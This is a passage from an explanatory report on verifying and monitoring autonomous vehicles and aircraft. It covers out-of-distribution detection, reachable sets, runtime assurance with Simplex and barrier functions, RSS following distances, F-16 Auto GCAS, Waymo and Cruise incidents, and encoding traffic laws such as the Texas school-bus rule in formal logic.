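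Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. In the example, the difficulty disappears if developers know that unusual images never have the same brightness as ordinary ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data required can depend on the case instead of being fixed in advance. This helps explain why detectors work reasonably well despite the theorems. But it is less useful for a safety argument, because developers who don't know which unusual inputs will occur may be unable to tell whether they have collected enough data.

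Unusual inputs are not always dangerous. For example, a car should respond to a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume as it would to any other pedestrian. Familiar inputs can also signal danger, as when an ordinary row of traffic cones marks a lane that would be very dangerous to enter.

### Allowing for people who may be hidden

Some hazards produce no sensor input. A person standing behind a parked van does not appear in any camera image, so neither a detector nor a monitor on its output can reveal them. Engineers can instead prepare for the worst case by computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment, assuming limits on how fast they can move. If the car's planned path avoids all these sets for as long as the car is moving, the car cannot hit anyone who stays within those limits.

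Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, leaving a gap of g metres between the van's side and its own path. Someone hidden in front of the van might step out at a speed of up to w metres per second. They become visible at the edge of the van and reach the car's path g/w seconds later. If the car reacts after r seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, it takes r + v/a seconds to stop from speed v. It is stationary in time if

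v ≤ a(g/w − r)

This simple version ignores the person's width and any movement along the road. With a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, it gives the following speeds:

| Assumed top speed of the person | Gap | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (brisk walk) | 1.5 m | 2.5 m/s (about 6 mph) |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 6.25 m/s (14 mph) |
| 3 m/s (jog) | 1.5 m | 1.25 m/s (about 3 mph) |
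| 6 m/s (sprint) | 1.5 m | 0 |

The car can wait before slowing down this much. At 10 metres per second, it travels 2.5 metres before it brakes and 10 metres while braking, so it can keep that speed until it is 12.5 metres from the place where someone might step out. Moving over to leave a wider gap helps a great deal, as the table shows.

The strength of this method is that the car does not have to predict what anyone intends to do, or even whether anyone is there. However, it makes the car more cautious than human drivers, who routinely pass parked vans at more than 6 mph. A car that allowed for sprinting children could not pass this van at all. Developers can make the car more useful by assuming that people move more slowly, but then the guarantee does not cover a child who runs.

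The sets also grow quickly with time. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 13 square metres after one second and 113 square metres after three. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared could be anywhere in a 20-metre stretch of road after two seconds. If it might also change lanes, the set soon covers the whole carriageway. Developers usually shrink these sets by assuming that others obey some traffic rules, for example that oncoming cars stay on their own side. A monitor can report when someone breaks such a rule, but by then there may be little time to react.

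The method also depends on perception, because the software has to recognise that the van hides part of the road. If it records the space in front of the van as empty, it will not compute a reachable set for that space, and the proof will not cover anyone who steps out of it.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones when the system's picture of the road was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo updated on 2 July, lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a construction zone that road agencies had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

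The company again restricted freeway driving and reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June, the date given in a letter from NHTSA. According to the recall report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. The remedy addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

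The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Another reason for the ban was an incident in which a Waymo car apparently tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

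Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November.

The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that these entries were harmless. The two recalls describe 24 entries, all without a collision. Even if the entries were independent, that record would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in up to 12 per cent of entries. We also cannot tell from the counts whether the June remedy reduced the problem, because the recall documents do not relate them to freeway miles driven.

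### A wrong model and a departure from the domain

Suppose closed lanes are outside a car's domain and the car fails to recognise the cones marking one. The car has left its domain, but its monitor uses the same picture of the road as the rest of the software. That picture shows the lane as open, so the monitor evaluates the condition ¬closed as true and reports nothing. The monitor needs a separate source of information, such as a list of planned closures. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones, but a list does not help if a crew closes a lane without notice.

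The model can also be wrong while the car is inside its domain. Suppose engineers allow driving in rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour because they calculated that the car can still brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a worn stretch of road, it can brake at only 3. The rain is within the limit, so every condition in the formula is true. But from 10 metres per second the car needs almost 17 metres to stop instead of 10, and a proof that assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared no longer applies.

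Leahy and colleagues argue that developers must be able to distinguish a system leaving its operating domain from an error in the model used to define that domain, and that neither ordinary monitors nor out-of-distribution detectors are designed to do so. The two problems need different remedies. A car that has left its domain can try to return to it, for example by taking the next exit. If the model is wrong, returning does not help, because the engineers used that model to set the domain's limits.

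A monitor can at least detect that something is wrong by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In the example, the model predicts that the car will slow from 10 to 5 metres per second in one second, but the wheel sensors measure 7. The comparison works only after the car has braked, and it does not identify the cause, which might be a worn road surface, worn brake pads, a steep hill or a faulty sensor.

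### What to do after an alarm

A monitor that checks a formula can detect a violation, but it has no information about which response is best. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a vehicle that no longer slows down as quickly as it should could brake earlier from then on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Worn brake pads might justify ending the trip, while a short stretch of worn road might require only a lower speed.

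Engineers usually prepare a fallback, such as pulling over, and have the car switch to it after an alarm. But the fallback is safe only within its own operating domain. A passenger told AJC that, during the Atlanta flood, her Waymo taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park for safety. Stopping in the lane may be the safest response to water on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway in heavy rain.

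Researchers have begun to let the system work out a new response while it is running. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, tested such a method on a simulated autonomous ship that has to avoid two types of crewed vessel:

1. Before the voyage, engineers divide the domain into situations, such as "no vessels of type A, a few of type B, and little time before a collision". From tests, they estimate the probability that each situation leads to each of the others or to a failure.
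2. During the voyage, the software updates these probabilities with what it observes.
3. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the ship is to fail within the next 50 situations.
4. If this probability is too high, the software excludes the situation with the worst result. In the model, the ship then stops there instead of continuing. The software recalculates and repeats this step until the ship meets its requirements or the software has excluded four situations.

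The researchers randomly disturbed the probabilities to create 20 variants that represented conditions outside the domain. A fixed controller broke at least one requirement in every variant. The adaptive method found a controller that met both requirements in 14 of them.

The requirements were very weak, however. The probability of a near collision within 50 situations had to be below 0.95, and the probability of having too little time to react had to be below 0.99. The experiment therefore shows that software can recalculate a guarantee during a voyage, but not that the ship would be safe.

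The calculation also assumes that the ship can make an emergency stop in any excluded situation and that no harm follows. In a busy shipping lane, a vessel behind might hit the stopped ship. The updated probabilities may be unreliable too, because a ship that has just entered unfamiliar conditions has few observations of them.

The software has to recognise a situation before it can adapt to it. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its operating domain. In their example, the software describes every situation by the number of vessels of each of two types and the time before a collision with the nearest one. A drifting shipping container is neither type of vessel, so the software might classify the water ahead as empty.

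## Enforcing safety while the system runs

A monitor that only reports a problem leaves the response to other software. Runtime assurance combines monitoring with a response by letting a simple, verified component override a complex, unverified one, which may be a neural network, a planner or a human pilot. The safety proof does not depend on how the complex component works, so developers can retrain or replace that component without repeating the proof.

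### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known version, called Simplex, has an advanced controller that does the job well, a backup controller that does little except keep the system safe, and a switch that chooses between them. The system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The switch predicts the state that would follow.
3. It checks whether the backup could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
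4. If so, the system carries out the proposed action. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step matters because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 mph. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. For a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a state is safe if the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the switch lets the car continue until the next step would leave it less than 10 metres from the obstacle, and then the backup brakes.

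The system provably stays in the safe set. It starts there, and at every step either the proposed action keeps it there or the backup acts, which also keeps it there. To guarantee this, engineers need to know the current state, what each action does and what the backup can do.

For a complicated machine, engineers can often identify only a small part of the safe set, so the switch intervenes in many harmless states. They can avoid some of these interventions by having the software simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. A car might end at a standstill, while an aeroplane, which cannot stop, might end up circling in clear air. The backup itself can be unverified, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system carries out the last one that passed the check. But predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

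Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backups and work out during operation which safe region applies. In their tests, this kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the advanced controller had learned by imitation.

### Control barrier functions

A car that drives normally until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can is unpleasant to ride in. Control barrier functions intervene more gradually. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. They also need a model of how the state x changes:

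dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the control input, such as acceleration, f(x) is the change that happens without it, and g(x) is its effect. The safety filter permits only inputs that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly when the system is far inside the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all when h is zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. The filter selects the permitted input closest to the advanced controller's command.

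For a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, we can use h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the braking rate. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u. With α(h) = h, measured per second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

At 10 metres per second, with a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, it has the following effects:

| Distance | h | What the filter permits |
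|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 | Acceleration of up to 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage |
| 20 m | 10 | Constant speed or braking |
| 15 m | 5 | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 | Braking at 5 m/s² |

The proof also requires that some available input satisfies the inequality in every safe state. Full braking always does so here, but finding a suitable h for a walking robot or a helicopter can be very difficult. The model has to be right too, because a filter that does not allow for worn brakes may let the car get too close to stop in time.

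Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the inequality to hold for every braking rate in a stated range, just as they can add a margin for measurement error. For rates between 3 and 5, they would use h = d − v²/6. The car would then have to be braking fully at 17 metres instead of 10, even when its brakes work perfectly.

Researchers disagree about how smooth these filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, meaning rapid changes in the control signal, with Simplex switching and recommend barrier functions to avoid it. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a disadvantage of safety filters. Whether a filter chatters probably depends on its implementation.

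### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, developers can discourage dangerous actions by penalising them in the reward, but this does not guarantee that the system will avoid them. A shield blocks these actions instead. Engineers first model which states each action can lead to. They then compute the safe states, from which the system can always avoid harm, by solving the same kind of game that determines whether a specification is realisable. In each safe state, the shield removes every action that might lead to an unsafe one, and the learned policy chooses from the rest.

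For example, a delivery robot is moving along a corridor that leads to a staircase. It moves a whole number of squares per step and can change that number by at most one each time. It is now moving two squares per step and has four squares of floor ahead. If it speeds up to three, it will have one square left after the next step. But it will then have to move at least two squares, and it will fall. The shield therefore blocks speeding up. It lets the robot continue at two, because the robot can then slow to one and stop with a square to spare.

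The proof covers any policy, including one that has barely begun to learn, so developers can use a shield while training on a real robot. But they must know the effect of every action. If the floor is slippery and the robot sometimes fails to slow down when it tries, continuing at two squares per step may already be fatal. A policy that trains behind a shield may also never learn to slow down by itself, so removing the shield later could be dangerous. According to Hobbs and colleagues, how best to include such protection in training is an open research question.

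### Following distance and the cost of caution

On a road, safety also depends on what other drivers do. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, so its designers cannot promise that it will never be in a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They aim to prove that a car following these rules will never cause a crash, provided that others behave within reasonable limits. The rules are their interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

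Their simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½cρ² + (vᵣ + cρ)²/(2b) − v𝒻²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. vᵣ and v𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, c is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, c = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second before it responds, then covers another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

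Whenever the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It analyses the two situations separately, assuming that a car must stop completely before it changes direction.

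If rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the formula gives a gap of about 62 metres. The proof is still valid, but a car that keeps only 43 metres no longer meets its conditions. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car in front at about 10.8 metres per second, or 24 mph. The rain might also weaken the front car's braking. If B falls in the same proportion, to 6, the required gap is 54 metres, still 11 more than the car keeps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, but someone has to measure those values, and the car has to detect which kind of road it is on.

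Choosing pessimistic values for everything would avoid this problem, but the road would carry less traffic. Setting B to infinity, as if the car in front could stop instantly, increases the gap on a dry road from 43 to 68 metres. With cars five metres long, one lane then carries about 980 cars an hour instead of 1,500. Other drivers are also likely to move into such large gaps, forcing the car to slow down each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. This makes the choice partly political, since someone must decide how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

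### Evidence from the F-16

People may also switch off a safety system that is too cautious. Before the F-16 fighter had automatic protection against flying into the ground, engineers gave it six different warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings also could not help a pilot who had passed out.

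The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in late 2014. It combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity to detect an imminent crash (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It works like Simplex with the pilot as the advanced controller. The software keeps predicting the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and when that path is about to touch a safety buffer above the terrain, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

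In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

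The designers achieved this by ranking collision prevention last among their priorities, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the team decided to count an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot in a later study thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

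The published tallies count saves but not nuisance activations, so they do not show how well the system has met this standard in service. Its adoption on more aircraft is indirect evidence that pilots accept it. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will put it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

Letting pilots override the recovery also has a drawback. They could always do so in early tests, but NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a member of the test team who saw an aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override.

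The F-16 is a favourable case because the ground is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A driverless car has to avoid people and vehicles that are not on any map, and no single manoeuvre is right for all of them.

Aviation also has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It gives developers a way to use an advanced controller that they cannot verify to normal certification standards, by concentrating verification on the monitors, the switch and the backups. The original version relied on Simplex, and its successor allows other kinds of filter.

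The standard allows for several backups, for example one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that keeps a drone out of forbidden airspace. Verifying each separately is not enough, because a climb away from the ground might take the drone into another aircraft. Designers can combine the backups into one system that accounts for all the dangers together, which is expensive, or have the switch deal with the most urgent danger first. The second option is easier to verify, but the drone may then violate one limit to stay within another.

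### When the fallback is dangerous

All these methods assume that the backup can reach a safe state. For a car, designers usually choose a standstill, either in the lane or at the side of the road. Two incidents in San Francisco show how either choice can go wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. The choice between these two fallbacks depended on perception, so the perception error led the car to choose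 the wrong one.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off its traffic lights. This time, the cars caused harm by standing still. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service.

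Such a backlog can grow quickly. If ten assistants each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 20. If 25 arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so adding assistants might not have solved the problem. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

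A proof about one car would probably have missed all this. Waiting briefly at a junction is a safe fallback for a single car if an answer comes soon, but the power cut made that assumption false for many cars at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. He also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

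In response, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that the company had added as a precaution.

Safety filters for driving usually check only for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, so a car that never moves again can pass. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that the vehicle can still complete its task, for example by reaching its checkpoints within its remaining budget while avoiding restricted areas.

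Engineers therefore have to analyse a fallback as carefully as normal operation. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands after a failure such as a lost signal. It has to navigate back without satellite positioning, and a collision on the way could in the worst case cause a fire or explosion. The team assessed these hazards and tested the return in a laboratory and a simulated mine.

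### Errors the verified part inherits

Critics can object that a verified filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. If the perception software misses a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and the next obstacle is a van 100 metres away, the barrier function uses d = 100 and lets the car accelerate. Smaller errors also matter. In the dry-road example, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is 18, the computed gap is almost 5 metres too short.

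Some designs address this by checking that each component is still sending input data and that the values are reasonable. Auto GCAS does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But the pilot then has no protection. Such checks can also miss an error that looks plausible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, although correlated misses weaken this protection.

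A better answer is to design the backup so that it needs less information than the advanced controller. Auto GCAS, for example, does not have to recognise anything. A car's emergency braking could similarly use a laser scanner to detect solid objects in its path without classifying them, so a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume would be no harder to detect than any other. The objection is then much weaker for collisions with large objects.

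It still applies to requirements that depend on what things mean. The school bus in Austin was on the other side of the road, and a filter that checked only for obstacles would have let the car drive past. To enforce the Texas rule, the verified part would itself have to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm.

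## Law, ethics and social norms as requirements

A safety filter that could recognise flashing lights and a stop arm would still need a written rule about how to respond to them. Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* provides one in ordinary English. When a school bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student and is operating its visual signal, a driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching it. The driver "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the driver to go on, or the visual signal stops operating. A driver on a separate roadway, for example beyond a central barrier, does not have to stop.

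### The Texas rule as a formula

Earlier, G (signals → stopped) served as a rough version of this law. Read literally, it would also stop a car on the next street, and it would not let a bus driver wave anyone past. A closer version defines when the duty to stop arises and what ends it:

duty = approaching ∧ bus_stopped ∧ loading ∧ signal ∧ ¬separate

release = bus_moving ∨ waved_on ∨ ¬signal

It also needs the operator W ("weak until"). The formula a W b means that a stays true until b becomes true, or forever if b never does. The rule then becomes two formulas:

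G (duty → (¬at_bus W ((stopped ∧ ¬at_bus) ∨ release)))

G ((duty ∧ stopped) → (stopped W release))

The top formula means that once the duty arises, the car does not reach the bus until the car has either stopped short of it or been released from the duty. The second means that a car that has stopped under this duty stays stopped until it is released. With the ordinary "until", the second formula would also require the release to happen eventually. No controller could guarantee that, because the bus might break down with its lights on.

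Both formulas are needed. The earliest event that Waymo traced to the fault behind its school-bus recall occurred on 22 September 2025. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The car violated the top formula, but because it never stopped, a monitor that checked only the other formula would have reported no violation.

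If engineers define "approaching" as "moving towards the bus", a stationary car is not approaching, so duty ∧ stopped is never true. The bottom formula then holds vacuously, and a car could stop for a moment and drive past without violating it. Engineers have to define "approaching" as something like "facing the bus and not yet past it".

The statute leaves many other choices to whoever writes the formula:

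| Wording of the law | What engineers have to decide |
|---|---|
| The bus has "stopped" | Below what measured speed, and for how long |
| It stopped "to receive or discharge a student" | How to tell why a bus has stopped |
| It is operating a "visual signal" | Whether this means the lights, the stop arm or both |
| It "resumes motion" | Whether rolling forward half a metre counts |
| The bus driver signals to proceed | Which gestures count, and which car they are meant for |
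| The road has "separate roadways" | Which kinds of divider are enough |

A single logical symbol in the definition of the visual signal can change when a car starts moving again. Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018), a notice from the state police, describes the signal as either flashing red lights or a stop sign. This gives signal = lights ∨ arm, so the signal is off only when the lights are off and the arm is folded. An engineer who wrote lights ∧ arm instead would release the car as soon as the arm folded, even if the lights were still flashing. Waymo's recall report describes cars that left before the bus "had deactivated its flashing lights and/or retracted its stop arm", which is consistent with either formula.

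Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult choice by making the formula stricter than the law. No sensor can reliably determine why a bus has stopped, since the only student may be standing behind it. If engineers delete "loading" from the duty, the car will also stop for a broken-down bus with its lights on, and may wait a long time for the lights to go off or the bus driver to wave it past. They could also delete "waved_on" from the release, but then the car would stay stopped even when the bus driver waved it past.

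Other choices depend on the map. Under the law, a left-turn lane does not by itself create separate roadways. The street in Austin where a Waymo car passed a bus on 12 January 2026 has such a lane, according to the NTSB, so drivers coming the other way had to stop. If a car's map had recorded the turn lane as a divider, the car would have wrongly treated oncoming drivers as exempt from stopping, even if its cameras had made no error.

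The phrase "from either direction" leaves out some of the ways a car can meet a bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes an incident in Atlanta in which a car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, turned left around it and continued down the road. Georgia has its own law, but under the Texas wording engineers would have to decide whether a side street counts as a "direction". The regulator avoided this problem by defining the behaviour it was investigating more broadly, to include passing a bus at any time while the stop arm is out and passing one that is only preparing to load.

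A remote assistant's permission does not end the duty. When the assistant in Michigan answered "No" on 12 January, that answer could matter legally only as evidence that the signal was off.

The meaning of "proceed" determines whether two Texas laws conflict. Section 545.156 requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on. If "proceed" means any forward movement, a car stopped in the left lane for a school bus cannot obey both laws. If it means driving past the bus, the car can pull over to the right before reaching the bus. The bottom formula above requires the car to stay stopped, so it creates a conflict that the legislature may not have intended. Replacing its last part with ¬at_bus W release removes the conflict, but also allows the car to creep towards the children.

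### Motorway and junction rules

The Texas rule is one section of a long code. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that nobody had yet published a comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. An early analysis of motorway driving started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, but gave no concrete formulas for most rules of behaviour, such as those on overtaking and right of way. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff had translated parts of the convention into higher-order logic, which is more expressive than temporal logic.

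Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has since formalised German rules for motorways (2020) and junctions (2022). *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, cites both papers. For motorways, Sebastian Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues drew on the national traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention and court decisions, because the regulation alone was not precise enough. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "until". In simplified form, their rule on following distance is

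G ((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → safe_distance)

The condition ¬recent_cut_in gives a driver a short time to restore the gap after another car moves into it. Without this exception, any driver could make the car behind break the rule just by changing lanes.

The group checked its motorway rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, and the human drivers did not always comply. A violation could mean that a driver broke the law, or that the formula is stricter than a court would be. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the rear car needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before it starts to brake. This is 9 metres for a response time of 0.3 seconds and 30 metres for one second. A driver who follows at 20 metres therefore complies if the rule assumes the shorter time and violates it if the rule assumes the longer one, and a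 recording of the cars' positions does not show which assumption is right. The share of drivers who comply depends partly on the values the researchers chose.

Junction rules also concern space, because priority depends on which parts of the junction each vehicle occupies or is about to enter. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds these spatial conditions to the logic and demonstrates the extended logic on three British rules.

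### A stalled car and a solid line

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a car that has broken down in a narrow lane. To pass at a comfortable distance, the driverless car has to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane. If it obeyed a ban on crossing the line literally, it would wait there until a tow truck arrived. Many traffic codes allow drivers to go around an obstruction after giving way to oncoming traffic, and most human drivers would do so anyway.

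In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks to handle such conflicts. Each rule gives every possible course of events a score, which is zero if the rule is kept and rises with the severity of the violation. The rulebook ranks the rules but can leave some pairs unranked. A course x is at least as good as a course y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better.

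For the stalled car, the scores might be as follows:

| Course of action | Collisions | Gap too narrow by | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 s |
| Cross when the road is clear | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m | 10 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 | 5 s |
| Cross in front of an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1.5 m | 3 s |

If the rules are ranked in the order of the columns, waiting is best because it violates only the lowest-ranked rule. If delay is ranked above the solid-line rule, crossing on a clear road becomes the best choice, but the car would also cross a solid line to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. The engineers can solve this by counting only the delay beyond the first minute and ranking that above the solid-line rule. Waiting for the tow truck then scores 1,740 seconds, so the car crosses. Waiting 20 seconds for a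 delivery van scores zero, so the car waits.

Different bodies can rank different rules. A regulator could rank avoiding collisions first and leave a city or a company to rank the remaining rules, as long as nobody reverses an order that is already fixed. If nobody ranks the rule about keeping a gap against the rule about staying within the line, the rulebook permits the vehicle either to cross the line or to pass with too small a gap.

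Strict ranking prevents the trade-offs that make reward functions hard to predict, but some of those trade-offs are reasonable. If keeping the gap ranks above avoiding delay, the car must accept any delay, however long, rather than leave a gap one centimetre too small. Applying the ranking correctly also depends on perception, because a car that mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of stalled cars will drive past it in the wrong lane.

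Defeasible logic handles exceptions more as a lawyer would, with rules that apply unless a stronger rule defeats them:

r₁: solid_line ⇒ ¬may_cross

r₂: solid_line ∧ blocked ⇒ may_cross

r₃: oncoming ⇒ ¬may_cross

with r₃ stronger than r₂, and r₂ stronger than r₁. If the software knows only that there is a solid line, it concludes that the car may not cross. When it learns that the lane is blocked, it reverses this conclusion, and when it detects an oncoming car, it reverses it again. In ordinary logic, r₁ and r₂ would contradict each other whenever the lane was blocked, and anything at all would follow from the contradiction. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues have used a logic of this kind to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia.

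### The school-bus recall

Waymo's software resolved a conflict of this type the wrong way when it ranked staying out of the way of priority vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. According to the recall report, the software had long had features for staying out of the way, but they caused school-bus violations only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. A model checker that tried every combination of beliefs would have included "the bus is signalling" together with "I am blocking the bus". If the priority had been written in a form a tool could check, the model checker could have exposed the fault before any change to the predictions led to violations.

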